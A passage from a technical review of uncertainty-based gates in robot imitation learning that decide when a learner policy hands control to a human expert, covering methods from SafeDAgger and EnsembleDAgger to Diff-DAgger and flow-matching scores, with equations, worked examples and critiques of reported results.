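$$y(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left\| \pi_{\text{learner}}(o) - \pi_{\text{expert}}(o) \right\|^2 \le \tau_e \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhang and Cho set $\tau_e$ to 0.0025, which allows a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, and ignored braking errors. The predictor outputs a probability $q$ that the learner is within the limit, and its training minimises the cross-entropy loss

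$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_n \log q_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-q_n)\Big]$$

If the predictor gives $q = 0.9$, the loss is 0.11 when the learner is within the limit and 2.30 when it is over the limit. The loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The predictor takes the output of the learner's last image-processing layer as input, rather than the camera image. This saves computation, but if the learner's layers discard information about a faint obstacle, the predictor can't detect it either.

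Training goes as follows:

1. The expert drives and records one dataset for the learner and a separate one for the predictor.
2. The learner trains on its own dataset. The predictor trains on both, with labels computed from the learner's current errors.
3. The learner drives, and the expert takes over whenever the predictor expects an error above the limit.
4. The system adds the states in which the predictor called the expert, with the expert's actions, to the learner's dataset and discards the rest.
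5. Both networks retrain, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

The predictor's data include every state the learner trained on, so many of the labels reflect the learner's training errors, which tend to be too low. Zhang and Cho reply that the separate dataset makes the predictor more robust than the learner in unseen states. They also argue that the predictor's task is simpler, since it may only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one.

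The separate dataset helps, but it stays the same size while the learner's dataset grows. Suppose the separate dataset has 10,000 frames and the learner's has grown to 100,000. Suppose also that the learner is over the limit on 20% of the separate frames but only 5% of the frames it trained on. It is then over the limit on 7,000 of the 110,000 frames. A predictor that fits these labels but can't tell the two datasets apart would estimate the risk at about 6%, when the risk on new frames is 20%. The 20% applies only to the expert's own driving, because the expert recorded the separate dataset too.

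### Results on the racing tracks

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The expert was a rule-based controller that received the car's exact position and its distance from other cars, while the learner received only a camera image. They collected data on seven tracks and tested on three others, for up to three laps each, with and without traffic.

With the gate on, even a learner trained by plain cloning drove perfectly. The expert was in control 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner also drove perfectly without the gate. Plain DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of new training frames (70,000 over the three rounds).

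Nine clean laps per condition are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a crash chance as high as 28% per lap. Zhang and Cho measured laps, damage and steering error, but not how many of the learner's errors the predictor missed. It may have missed many, because the cloned learner was over the limit on about 22% of the training frames, while the gate gave the expert control at most 11% of the time. The test tracks may also have been easier than the training tracks. Even if the predictor did miss errors, one that is slightly over the limit and lasts a thirtieth of a second rarely matters.

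After looking at a sample of frames, Zhang and Cho thought the predictor reacted mainly to other cars and sharp curves. Such a predictor could be useful on ordinary roads and still miss an unfamiliar scene with neither. In one additional run, they trained it to forecast errors one second ahead, which would give a human some time to take over, and saw a similar trend. The final version of their paper, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (2017), replaced "Autonomous" in the earlier title with "Simulated", which describes the evidence better.

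### Switching off parts of one network

*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) estimated uncertainty from a single network. Dropout switches off each unit of a network at random with probability $d$ during training, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. Normally all units stay on after training. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps switching units off during use, runs the same observation through the network $N$ times, and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. The versions of the network with different units switched off serve as the members of an ensemble.

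DropoutDAgger's gate counts how many of the outputs $a_1, \dots, a_N$ fall close to the expert's action:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{\, j : \left\| a_j - a_{\text{expert}} \right\| \le \tau \,\right\}$$

If $\hat{p}$ is at least $p$, the learner acts on the average output. Suppose $\tau = 0.3$, $p = 0.6$ and the expert would steer straight ahead (0). If eight of ten outputs lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the learner acts. If the outputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, only about three are close enough, so the expert acts even though the average may be exactly 0. A gate that compared only the average with the expert's action would let the learner steer in that case.

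This rule can protect a robot during training, but it requires the expert's action at every step, so it can't be used to decide when to call back an expert who is busy elsewhere.

The first test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns points for running forward. Menda and colleagues measured safety by the score of the learner and expert together, averaged over 50 episodes. Among the methods that let the learner act, only DropoutDAgger kept this score at the expert's level, even with noise added to the learner's readings. Its learner improved about as fast as the others. In the second test, a simulated car had to leave a room using noisy distance measurements. DropoutDAgger was again safe and trained the best learner, while the simple comparison with the expert's action was also safe there but taught the learner less. Because DropoutDAgger always uses the expert's action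 too, these results don't show that the dropout spread alone can identify errors.

The size of the spread also depends on $d$, which the engineer chooses. For a single layer with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_i$, with the usual rescaling to keep the average output unchanged, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{d}{1-d}\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2$$

Raising $d$ from 0.05 to 0.10 multiplies the variance by 2.1 even if the weights, and therefore what the network has learned, stay the same. The amount of training data affects the variance only through the weights. Menda and colleagues list $d$, $p$ and $\tau$ as settings the engineer must choose, and they found that $d$ affected how sensitive learning was to $p$ and $\tau$.

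### Doubt and discrepancy

A year later, the same three researchers replaced dropout with an ensemble. In EnsembleDAgger, the learner acts only if it passes two tests:

$$\underbrace{\left\| \bar{a} - a_{\text{expert}} \right\|^2 \le \tau}_{\text{discrepancy rule}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\sigma^2 \le \chi}_{\text{doubt rule}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average output of the networks and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. The expert's action is needed for comparison only when the networks agree, which Menda and colleagues describe as a saving, but the expert has to act anyway when they disagree. The expert can do something else only if the doubt rule is used alone.

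The doubt rule is meant to keep the system away from danger. Experts usually avoid dangerous states, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous. Disagreement can therefore serve as a rough warning even if nobody has told the system which states are dangerous.

Menda and colleagues first tested the rules on a simulated pendulum that a motor must balance. The state is just an angle and a speed, so they could plot every state in which a gate let the learner act. The motor is so weak that even the expert can't bring the pendulum back once it has swung too far. The learner was an ensemble of ten networks.

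One experiment used thresholds that let the learner act in the same share of states under each rule. The states allowed by the doubt rule clustered around the demonstrations, while those allowed by the discrepancy rule were scattered, because the learner's output happened to match the expert's in states it had never seen. With the doubt rule, the learner explored up to the edge of the familiar states before the expert took over, and it learned to recover from many more starting positions.

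A second experiment used fixed thresholds and 30 repetitions of six training rounds. With the doubt rule ($\chi = 0.001$), the pendulum never reached a state from which the expert couldn't recover. With the discrepancy rule it sometimes did, both at $\tau = 0.1$ and at the stricter $\tau = 0.05$. However, the discrepancy rule let the learner act in a region many times larger, so the doubt rule prevented these failures partly by being more restrictive. Thirty repetitions without a failure are also consistent with a failure chance of up to about 10% per repetition.

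Menda and colleagues used five networks on HalfCheetah, tried five thresholds for each rule, and sampled each setting 100 times. For the same loss in the combined score, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Using both rules together always raised the combined score but improved the learner at only one setting, and only slightly. This test had no strict definition of failure.

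Menda and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. It treats familiar states as safe, which fails at bottlenecks where the expert must regularly pass close to danger. On a narrow bridge, for example, the networks may agree because the demonstrations include many crossings, while a small steering error would still be fatal. The doubt rule also places no limit on how far the learner can depart from the expert in familiar states, as expected from the ensemble identity. The method assumes that the expert mostly acts in one way in each situation, so it can fail when several actions are valid. The paper gives no procedure for choosing $\chi$ and $\tau$, though HG-DAgger later set a threshold from human takeovers.

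### The size of the spread

Menda and colleagues chose ensembles over dropout after a small curve-fitting test. They used each method to fit a wavy line through eight noise-free points and compared the results with those of a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the data. Two kinds of ensemble looked most like the Gaussian process, and the simpler one needed 300 passes through the data, while dropout needed 2,400.

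To make comparison easier, the plots rescale each method's spread to the same total as the reference. The test therefore compares how uncertainty varies across states, not how large it is. If an ensemble's spread were a tenth of the Gaussian process's everywhere, the rescaled plots would match exactly. But a gate compares the raw spread with its threshold, so a gate using the ensemble could let the learner act in nearly every state where one using the Gaussian process would call the expert.

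Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, tackles this problem directly. The spread depends partly on how the networks' random starting weights happen to differ, so it is hard to know in advance which threshold is right. CubeDAgger fixes the threshold $\bar\sigma$ first and trains the networks to fit it. With $a$ as the expert's action, $a_k$ as the output of network $k$ and $\epsilon$ as a very small number, the constraint simplifies to

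$$\epsilon\,\bar\sigma \;\le\; \max_k |a - a_k| \;\le\; \bar\sigma$$

On the training data, every network should be within $\bar\sigma$ of the expert, but the networks shouldn't all match the expert perfectly. If this constraint holds, the spread on the training data is below the threshold $\bar\sigma$, which reduces false alarms there. The constraint doesn't force the spread above $\bar\sigma$ in unfamiliar states, so the learner may still fail to query the expert when it should.

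CubeDAgger also replaces switching with a weighted compromise between the expert's action and those of the networks. The expert gets more weight when the networks' uncertainty is high or their actions are far from the expert's. This avoids sudden jumps in the commands, but the expert must steer all the time. The last change adds random exploration that varies smoothly over time, so the robot doesn't shake.

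Kobayashi compared CubeDAgger with two versions of EnsembleDAgger on three simulated robots, with 21 random seeds per setting. Both versions limited the ensemble's spread to 0.1, but they differed in how far the learner's action could be from the expert's. In the looser version, which allowed a difference of up to 1, the learner often took actions unlike the expert's, and scores during training fell sharply. The ensemble's spread must have been within the limit each time the learner took such an action. In the stricter version, which allowed a difference of up to 0.1, the expert acted most of the time and the final policy was less robust to disturbances. CubeDAgger lost less of the score during training than the looser version and produced a more robust policy. All ten members of each ensemble shared their hidden layers and differed only in the output layer, so they may have agreed more than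 ten separate networks would.

Kobayashi then had a person teach a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. Under EnsembleDAgger, the learner took control early and made wrong movements. The operator exaggerated commands to regain control, and the sudden switches caused collisions with the walls. With CubeDAgger, 30 minutes of teaching produced policies that scooped all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. In most of the failures, the policy scooped two balls and then appeared to treat the task as finished, because the last ball was hidden behind the net. Kobayashi ran three training trials with CubeDAgger but only one with EnsembleDAgger, because it was too tiring for the operator, so the comparison on the real robot is only suggestive.

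### Training a policy to avoid disagreement

An ensemble can also guide training without querying an expert. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) trains several policies on random resamples of the demonstrations, then lets a learner practise in the simulator. The learner receives a reward of +1 where the ensemble's disagreement is below a cutoff and −1 where it is above. The cutoff is a high percentile of the disagreement on the demonstrations. Training alternates between this reinforcement learning and ordinary cloning, so the learner copies the expert in familiar states and learns to return to them when it drifts away.

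The cloning part is essential. If the expert sometimes takes a slightly worse action, the ensemble's disagreement can be low for both that action and the better one, so the reward alone won't favour the better one.

The theory shows how much the method depends on the ensemble. Brantley and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi_{\text{learner}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + 3u\kappa\varepsilon T, \qquad \kappa = \min_U \frac{\alpha(U)}{\beta(U)}$$

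where $\varepsilon$ measures how imperfectly training minimises its losses, and $U$ can be any set of states. The number $\alpha(U)$ is the largest factor by which any candidate policy visits a state in $U$ more often than the expert does. The number $\beta(U)$ is the smallest ensemble variance found anywhere outside $U$. If the learner can reach a state that the expert never visits, and the ensemble agrees exactly there, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

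In the worked example with three states, the ensemble's probabilities for the unvisited state are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of $1/12$ and a $\kappa$ of about 12. With $u = 1$, the bound is tighter than the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for plain cloning on tasks longer than 36 steps. If the probabilities had a standard deviation of only 0.01, $\kappa$ would be about 10,000, and the bound would be tighter only beyond 30,000 steps. The example assumes an ideal Bayesian ensemble, which real networks may not resemble.

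On six Atari games, the method often did far better than plain cloning, and it sometimes matched the expert when trained on a few demonstrations. On six simulated control tasks, it did about as well as cloning on most and clearly better on one. A version that used dropout instead of an ensemble also worked well.

A later test on a driving game was less encouraging. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) used CarRacing, which counts as solved at an average score of 900. With a single demonstration, the method improved on the best cloned policy by 61% or 112%, depending on the expert. With 20 demonstrations, one learner's score rose from 437 after cloning to 802 at its best checkpoint, then fell to 218 by the end of training. Petrazzini and Antonelo chose the best checkpoint using the true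 game score, which an imitation learner normally doesn't have. They trained each configuration only once, but when they ran the policies with their usual randomness, scores in every configuration peaked early and then fell.

For learners whose actions always stayed within the valid range, the disagreement often remained below the threshold even when the car drove badly or left the track. The reward was therefore almost always +1, which gave the learner little to learn from. Larger ensembles and wider networks didn't prevent the decline.

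Part of the problem may be the formula for the score, $u(s,a) = a^\top \Sigma(s)\, a$, where $\Sigma(s)$ is the covariance of the ensemble's outputs. The formula multiplies the disagreement by the square of the action's size. If the networks' steering has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the learner uses no pedal, a full turn ($a = 1$) scores 0.25, while a slight turn ($a = 0.1$) scores 0.0025. A car rolling straight ahead with no pedal scores zero, however much the networks disagree. A gate that uses the plain variance doesn't have this problem.

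### Comparisons with newer gates

*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) compared the early methods and ThriftyDAgger on five simulated tasks. ThriftyDAgger calls the expert when the members of an ensemble disagree or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low (*Physical AI*). Each method started with the same demonstrations and could collect 20 more. The table shows how often the resulting learner, using camera images, succeeded on its own from new starting positions.

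| Task | Before | SafeDAgger | DropoutDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid | 47.0% | 88.8% | 88.4% | 88.8% | 88.7% |
| Pushing a block | 43.3% | 78.1% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 79.3% |
| Lifting a cube | 66.4% | 99.6% | 97.2% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Wiping a surface | 45.2% | 69.6% | 83.2% | 84.4% | 69.2% |
| Opening a door | 43.1% | 82.4% | 81.8% | 83.0% | 82.8% |

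SafeDAgger, DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed similarly on most tasks, with a large gap only on wiping. When the learner received exact positions instead of images, the three methods were within four percentage points of each other on all five tasks. A gate based on the policy's own training loss did better than all three on pushing, wiping and opening a door.

These results measure how useful the collected demonstrations were, not how reliably a gate catches failures. A gate could miss half the failures and still collect 20 useful demonstrations. Khanal and colleagues also changed which failure the expert corrected and where the new demonstration began, which raised success an average of 2.8 percentage points above the best rival.

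Other recent gates use different signals. *TubeDAgger* (2025) calculates which states the system could reach, and *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a model that estimates how well the task is progressing. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) uses a policy made of several subnetworks and a router that sets how much each one contributes. It detects when the router doesn't clearly favor one subnetwork, but uses the known order of the task's phases to ignore normal transitions between them.

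Cai and colleagues return to SafeDAgger's idea of predicting errors. They train a network to output −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the learner's action if it differs too much from the expert's. A second training term passes high values back to earlier moments, so the gate can trigger a request for help before the mistake. In simulation, this improved takeover cost and learning efficiency by 40% over ThriftyDAgger. However, the labels come from states where the expert took over, which the learner also trains on. As the learner begins to reproduce the expert's actions there, the predicted need for help falls, even if the learner would still make the same mistake in a slightly different state.

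## Experiments that use the policy's own training loss as its uncertainty

SafeDAgger needs a second network to estimate uncertainty, and EnsembleDAgger needs several. This takes a lot of compute with generative policies, which produce actions by diffusion or flow matching and take a long time to train. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) proposed *Diff-DAgger*, whose gate needs only one diffusion policy. While the robot works, the gate computes the policy's training loss on the action the policy has just generated.

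### How a diffusion policy learns

Training starts from an observation $o$ and the action sequence $a$ that the expert carried out next. The training procedure picks a noise level $t$ at random, draws normally distributed noise $\epsilon$, and mixes it with the action:

$$\tilde{a} = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,a + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is near 1 at low noise levels and near 0 at high ones. The network $f_\theta$ receives the mixture, the observation and the noise level, and has to work out what the noise was. The loss is its average squared error:

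$$L(o,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left\|\epsilon - f_\theta(o, \tilde{a}, t)\right\|^2$$

Suppose the expert steered 0.5, the noise is 1 and $\alpha_t = 0.64$. The mixture is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.0$. A network that has learned from the camera image that the expert steers about 0.5 here can work backwards to a noise of 1. If it outputs 0.7 instead, the squared error is 0.09. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an action remains. (Lee and colleagues had their networks predict a weighted combination of noise and action, which trains faster, but the principle is the same.)

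### The Diff-DAgger gate

At each decision, Diff-DAgger does the following:

1. The policy generates an action sequence $\hat{a}$ for the current observation.
2. The gate mixes $\hat{a}$ with fresh noise 512 times, at random noise levels.
3. The network estimates the noise each time, and its average error $L(o,\hat{a})$ becomes the uncertainty score $u(s)$.
4. The gate compares the score with a threshold $\tau$, which is a high quantile of the losses on the training demonstrations. Lee and colleagues mostly used the 99% quantile, which 1% of the training examples exceed.
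5. If the score exceeds $\tau$ at $K$ decisions in a row, the gate calls the expert. Otherwise the robot carries out the action.

The expert then finishes the task, which adds a new demonstration to the training data. After a fixed number of interventions, the policy retrains and the gate recalculates $\tau$. The expert also takes over if the robot runs out of time without requesting help.

Requiring several violations in a row filters out violations that occur by chance. With a 90% quantile, one familiar decision in ten exceeds the threshold, but two in a row would exceed it only once in a hundred times if they were independent. Lee and colleagues set $K$ to 1 or 2, so the filter delays the call by at most one decision.

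### Several valid actions

The main argument for this score is that ensembles can show high uncertainty simply because more than one action works. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated point that can reach its goal by going either way around a circle. Suppose five diffusion policies have all learned both routes, and each picks one at random. If three go right (+1) and two go left (−1), the variance is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, although none of them lacks information. Over 100 runs, the ensemble's spread distinguished unfamiliar positions from those along either path, but not from the point where the paths split.

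The diffusion loss can stay low at the fork. Once the policy has chosen to go right, the gate adds noise only to that action. At low noise levels, the noisy action is still much closer to right than to left, so the network can estimate the noise accurately. At high noise levels, the network can't determine the action's direction, but it can't do so for the training demonstrations either, so the threshold already allows for that error.

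Forks can also cause an ensemble to miss failures. Suppose its spread is about 0.02 on four fifths of the training states and about 1 on the remaining fifth, where the experts took different routes. The threshold, set at the 90% quantile, is about 1. If the robot reaches an unfamiliar state where the spread is 0.5, the gate won't call, although 0.5 is 25 times the spread in an ordinary state. Without the forks, the threshold would have been about 0.02 and the gate would have called.

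### Predicting failures in simulation

Lee and colleagues tested the gates on three simulated tasks, which were stacking one cube on another, pushing a T-shaped block into position, and plugging a charger into a socket. They trained each policy until it succeeded about half the time, then ran it without an expert from 100 random starting positions and recorded whether the gate would have called one. They compared their method with an ensemble of five diffusion policies and with ThriftyDAgger, which also uses an ensemble. All three methods used the same quantile and the same $K$ within each task.

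The table gives the share of failed episodes in which the gate called, followed by the share of successful episodes in which it raised a false alarm.

| Task | Diff-DAgger | Ensemble | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.88 / 0.23 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.79 |
| Pushing, one expert | 0.83 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Pushing, two experts | 1.00 / 0.48 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.58 / 0.34 |
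| Plugging | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.73 | 0.26 / 0.69 |

Diff-DAgger separated failures from successes best in every row. The other two methods missed many failures in only two of the four rows, although Lee and colleagues write that they do so in most tasks. In stacking and in pushing with one expert, these methods' main fault was false alarms. In pushing with one expert, they missed no failures, while Diff-DAgger missed 17%.

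The two pushing experts preferred to rotate the block in opposite directions, and Lee and colleagues think this variety raised the ensembles' thresholds, as in the example of the forks. That fits the results, since adding the second expert turned an ensemble that nearly always called into one that rarely did. It explains the plugging results less well. The plugging expert was a motion planner, which may well have varied its routes, but the same kind of planner demonstrated stacking, where the ensembles called too often.

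The plugging results for the other two methods are also strange, because both gates called in a larger share of successful episodes than failed ones. Reversing the ensemble's decisions would have caught 78% of the failures with 27% false alarms. The paper also reports accuracies of 0.37 for the ensemble and 0.21 for ThriftyDAgger, which are inconsistent with the catch and false-alarm rates. Accuracy has to lie between the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, which are 0.22 and 0.27 for the ensemble and 0.26 and 0.31 for ThriftyDAgger.

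With around 50 failures per task, a true positive rate of 0.68 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The test also counts a failure as caught if the gate calls at any time in the episode, even too late. In one plugging run that Lee and colleagues show, Diff-DAgger called at 9.1 seconds, when the charger slipped in the gripper. In another, ThriftyDAgger called at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger.

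Policies trained with Diff-DAgger's interventions also performed better on their own. On the plugging task with camera images, the final policy succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 49% for plain cloning and 37% for the ensemble method, all with the same number of demonstrations. On a physical robot, Lee and colleagues compared Diff-DAgger only with cloning. Diff-DAgger stacked cubes in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 12 for cloning, and loaded bread into a toaster in 19, compared with 16. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Using one policy instead of five also made each round of retraining on the pushing task 7.8 times faster.

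Later comparisons mostly support the score. In Khanal and colleagues' tests, Diff-DAgger's final policies beat those of the next best established gate by 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points on pushing, wiping and door-opening tasks, though only the largest gap clearly exceeds the noise. That gap was on pushing with a single expert, so the score's advantage doesn't seem to depend on experts who disagree. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tested the loss on re-noised actions as a failure detector and ranked it second to STAC, which measures how well a policy's successive plans agree.

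### A wrong action can have a low loss

The score measures how well the policy can restore its own action, and the expert's action doesn't enter the calculation. Suppose that in some state the network has learned that the only possible action is $c$. Its estimate of the noise is then $(\tilde{a} - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,c)/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, and its squared error on any action $a$ works out as

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(a-c)^2$$

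Suppose the policy generates $c = 0.30$ while the expert would steer −0.20. With $\alpha_t = 0.64$, the loss on the expert's action is 0.44, which would reveal the mistake, but the loss on the policy's own action is zero. A confidently wrong diffusion policy can therefore get the lowest possible uncertainty score, just as an ensemble can agree on a wrong action.

The score probably works as often as it does because real networks are less consistent than this in unfamiliar states. Training makes the network's corrections consistent across noise levels, but only near the demonstrations. Elsewhere, the corrections that produced an action may not match those the network makes when given the same action with new noise. Such a mismatch raises the loss, but training does not guarantee that one will occur.

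Experiments on reinforcement learning data show that the source of the action matters. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) used a diffusion model's reconstruction error to detect actions that the researchers had altered. It flagged an action when the error exceeded the 99% quantile for normal data. Detection was nearly perfect for large changes and weaker for small ones. However, the altered actions came from outside the model, and a gate has to evaluate an action that the same network has just generated. *DUO* (2026) combined reconstruction error with a measure of the network's sensitivity and scored whole stretches of movement. It did no better than chance at separating one set of recordings from a broader training set that contained similar movements. This result may be correct if the movements were familiar to the network, but a robot can also fail while making familiar movements.

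The threshold comes from demonstrations that the policy has already fitted. Losses on these demonstrations tend to be too low, which makes the threshold too low and by itself would cause false alarms. But the policy's own actions may also have unusually low losses because, as Cowling suggested, these networks may pull noisy actions towards memorised ones. If the policy generates an action close to a memorised one, it will probably restore that action well, whether or not it suits the situation. The arm that never left its starting position could easily pass such a test, because staying still was a memorised action.

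*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole path from noise to action, which gives more information than the final action alone. Its policy learns a numerical score for actions, called an energy, and generates an action by moving towards higher energy. Training fixes how much the energy should rise along the way, and the gate calls the expert when the actual rise differs from this several times in a row. But the method measures progress towards the action the policy ends up with, so a regular path to a wrong action would still get a low uncertainty score.

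### Asking at the fork

*Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) presents a score for diffusion policies that is deliberately high at a fork. At each step it collects the network's corrections for many noisy actions within a small neighbourhood. The score is low if the corrections all point the same way and high if they point towards different actions. A second term adds the spread within each group of corrections. The threshold is the 95% quantile of scores on held-out data, which avoids the problem with demonstrations the policy has already fitted.

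He and colleagues measured how many steps a person had to control for the robot to reach 100% success on three simulated tasks. The robot had to lift objects it had never seen, place one cup in another when the cameras didn't show the alignment well, and open whichever of three drawers the person wanted.

| Task | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger | He and colleagues | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
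| Lifting new objects | 33.5 | 30.2 | 16.9 | 76.6 |
| Stacking cups | 21.2 | 32.0 | 5.4 | 147.8 |
| Opening a drawer | 17.2 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 114.8 |

On four tasks with a physical robot, the method needed help on about 8% of steps. These figures measure how efficiently each gate used the person's time but don't include separate rates of missed queries and false alarms.

In the drawer task, He and colleagues acknowledge that the policy has learned to open all three drawers, so in that sense it has no reason to be uncertain, but it hasn't been told which one to open. Asking for help is useful there because the person knows which drawer to open. At a traffic island where both sides are equally safe, asking would be a false alarm. The network's corrections can show that there are several options, but whether the choice matters depends on the task.

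A policy's own samples can also miss actions it is able to perform. The demonstrations were split equally between opening the top, middle and bottom drawers, but in 100 unassisted runs the policy opened the bottom drawer 85 times, the middle drawer 15 times and the top drawer never. It could still open the top drawer when a person steered the arm towards it.

Plain output variance did badly when He and colleagues tested it on cup stacking. The variance was highest as the robot approached the first cup, which it always picked up, and low as the robot failed to fit one cup into the other. At that point the outputs fell into two groups, with little variance within each. A STAC-like consistency score also did poorly. It flagged ordinary reversals of motion, such as lowering the gripper and then raising it, and it flagged problems too late for a person to prevent damage. This doesn't contradict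 STAC's good result as a failure detector, because a detector can correctly identify a failure after it has happened.

To use He and colleagues' score, the engineer must choose the radius of the neighbourhood. When they used the score to collect corrections for the lifting policy, a radius of 0.05 gave 63% success after 20 steps of human help, while a radius of 0.01 gave 46% after 60 steps.

### Ensembles and dropout with diffusion policies

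Some researchers still estimate a generative policy's uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, trained an ensemble of diffusion policies on about 100 simulated demonstrations of a robot inserting a surgical needle. They recorded how much the policies disagreed during familiar runs, then used a statistical test to flag disagreement that didn't fit this record. Their threshold therefore reflects how the ensemble behaves when it controls the robot, which training demonstrations can't show.

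The ensemble flagged an unfamiliar camera angle throughout the runs. But when the robot dropped the needle at step 8, the ensemble didn't flag it until step 30, perhaps because the gripper and the practice tissue mostly hid the needle from the camera. A single run could take even longer to cross the threshold, because the detector used the highest spread among 12 runs. Empleo and colleagues displayed the warnings without handing over control, so the study doesn't show whether a surgeon could have taken over in time.

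They also point out that, unlike in the fork example, the spread can change during a task. A needle can approach the entry point along many paths, but all the paths must end there, so the spread is large at the start and small at the end. The large early spread could mean either many good routes or a lack of knowledge. A single threshold for the whole task has to be high enough to allow the spread during the approach, which makes it less sensitive during the insertion, where errors matter most. The robot also carries out the average of the ensemble's actions, which is risky at a fork.

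In *VR-DAgger*, Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues (2026) used uncertainty for a less demanding task, choosing which moments of a failed episode to show a person. They ran a diffusion policy in simulation. For each episode that failed, they ran the policy ten times at every moment with dropout switched on and picked the three moments with the highest variance. A person watched two-second clips of these moments in a virtual reality headset, chose the one that most needed correcting, and demonstrated the rest of the task from there.

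Collecting a correction this way took about 40% less time than watching whole failed episodes. The table shows success rates after 50 initial demonstrations and 100 corrections, or 150 ordinary demonstrations for cloning. The harder starting positions never appeared in the corrections.

| Task | Cloning | Person watches whole episodes | Clips chosen by dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a pan | 50% | 67% | 72% |
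| Moving a pan, harder start | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| Opening a drawer, harder start | 79% | 92% | 86% |
| Turning a valve, harder start | 84% | 98% | 92% |

The simulator detected the failures, so the dropout score was used only to rank moments within a failed episode, and a person could ignore two of the three suggested moments. Zurbrügg and colleagues didn't compare the suggested clips with randomly chosen ones, so the benefit could come largely from showing people short clips. The variance may also partly reflect the diffusion policy's starting noise, which changes its output even without dropout.

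### A score that shrinks as the solver improves

Another group of methods estimates which network weights are consistent with the training data, then calculates how uncertainty about the weights affects the generated action. This can imitate a large ensemble with a single policy, but *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one such method, BayesDiff, severely underestimates the resulting uncertainty in the action.

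A flow-matching policy turns noise into an action in $T$ small steps, each of length $1/T$. Suppose a different but equally plausible set of weights would change the direction of travel by a random amount with variance $v$. The same weights act at every step, so in the simplest case the changes all point the same way and add up to a final variance of

$$\left(T \times \frac{1}{T}\right)^2 v = v$$

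BayesDiff in effect draws new weights at every step. The changes then partly cancel, and the final variance is only

$$T \times \left(\frac{1}{T}\right)^2 v = \frac{v}{T}$$

With 100 steps, the reported variance is a hundredth of the correct one. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this decline with $T$ also holds for real policies, up to a constant factor. Increasing the number of steps to generate more accurate actions therefore makes the uncertainty estimate worse.

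On three simulated tasks, BayesDiff's estimates were only 6% to 23% of the variance that they measured by drawing thousands of sets of weights. Rescaling the estimates wouldn't fix them, because BayesDiff also correctly identified at most 40% of the most and least uncertain observations. Their own method, which tracks the link between the weights and the partly formed action, came within 0.2% of the measured variance and correctly identified 77% to 93% of those observations. The measured variance is itself an approximation, since it covers only the weights in the network's last layer.

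Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also describe DEUA, which combines this approach with the central step of Diff-DAgger. It adds noise to the generated action and measures how much the corrections differ between sets of weights, whereas Diff-DAgger measures the size of the error. In principle, this distinguishes ignorance from a choice between valid actions better than comparing finished actions does, because every set of weights corrects the same noisy action instead of generating its own. But DEUA's score is also low if all the sets would restore the same wrong action.

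## Tests of uncertainty scores on large robot policies

A VLA policy performs many tasks from written instructions, and its training data usually cover some tasks much better than others. An uncertainty score can help an engineer find the tasks that need more demonstrations. A gate needs a more precise score that predicts which attempts at the same task will fail. In tests so far, the best scores find weak tasks well but predict failed attempts little better than chance, unless something visible has changed.

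### Comparing two velocity fields

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, propose a score called *velocity-field disagreement* for policies that use flow matching. Training such a policy starts with an expert's action sequence $a$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them along a straight line:

$$x_s = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,a$$

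The mixture $x_s$ is pure noise $\epsilon$ at $s = 0$ and the expert's action $a$ at $s = 1$. The network receives $x_s$, $s$ and the observation, and learns to predict the *velocity* $a - \epsilon$, which is the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps.

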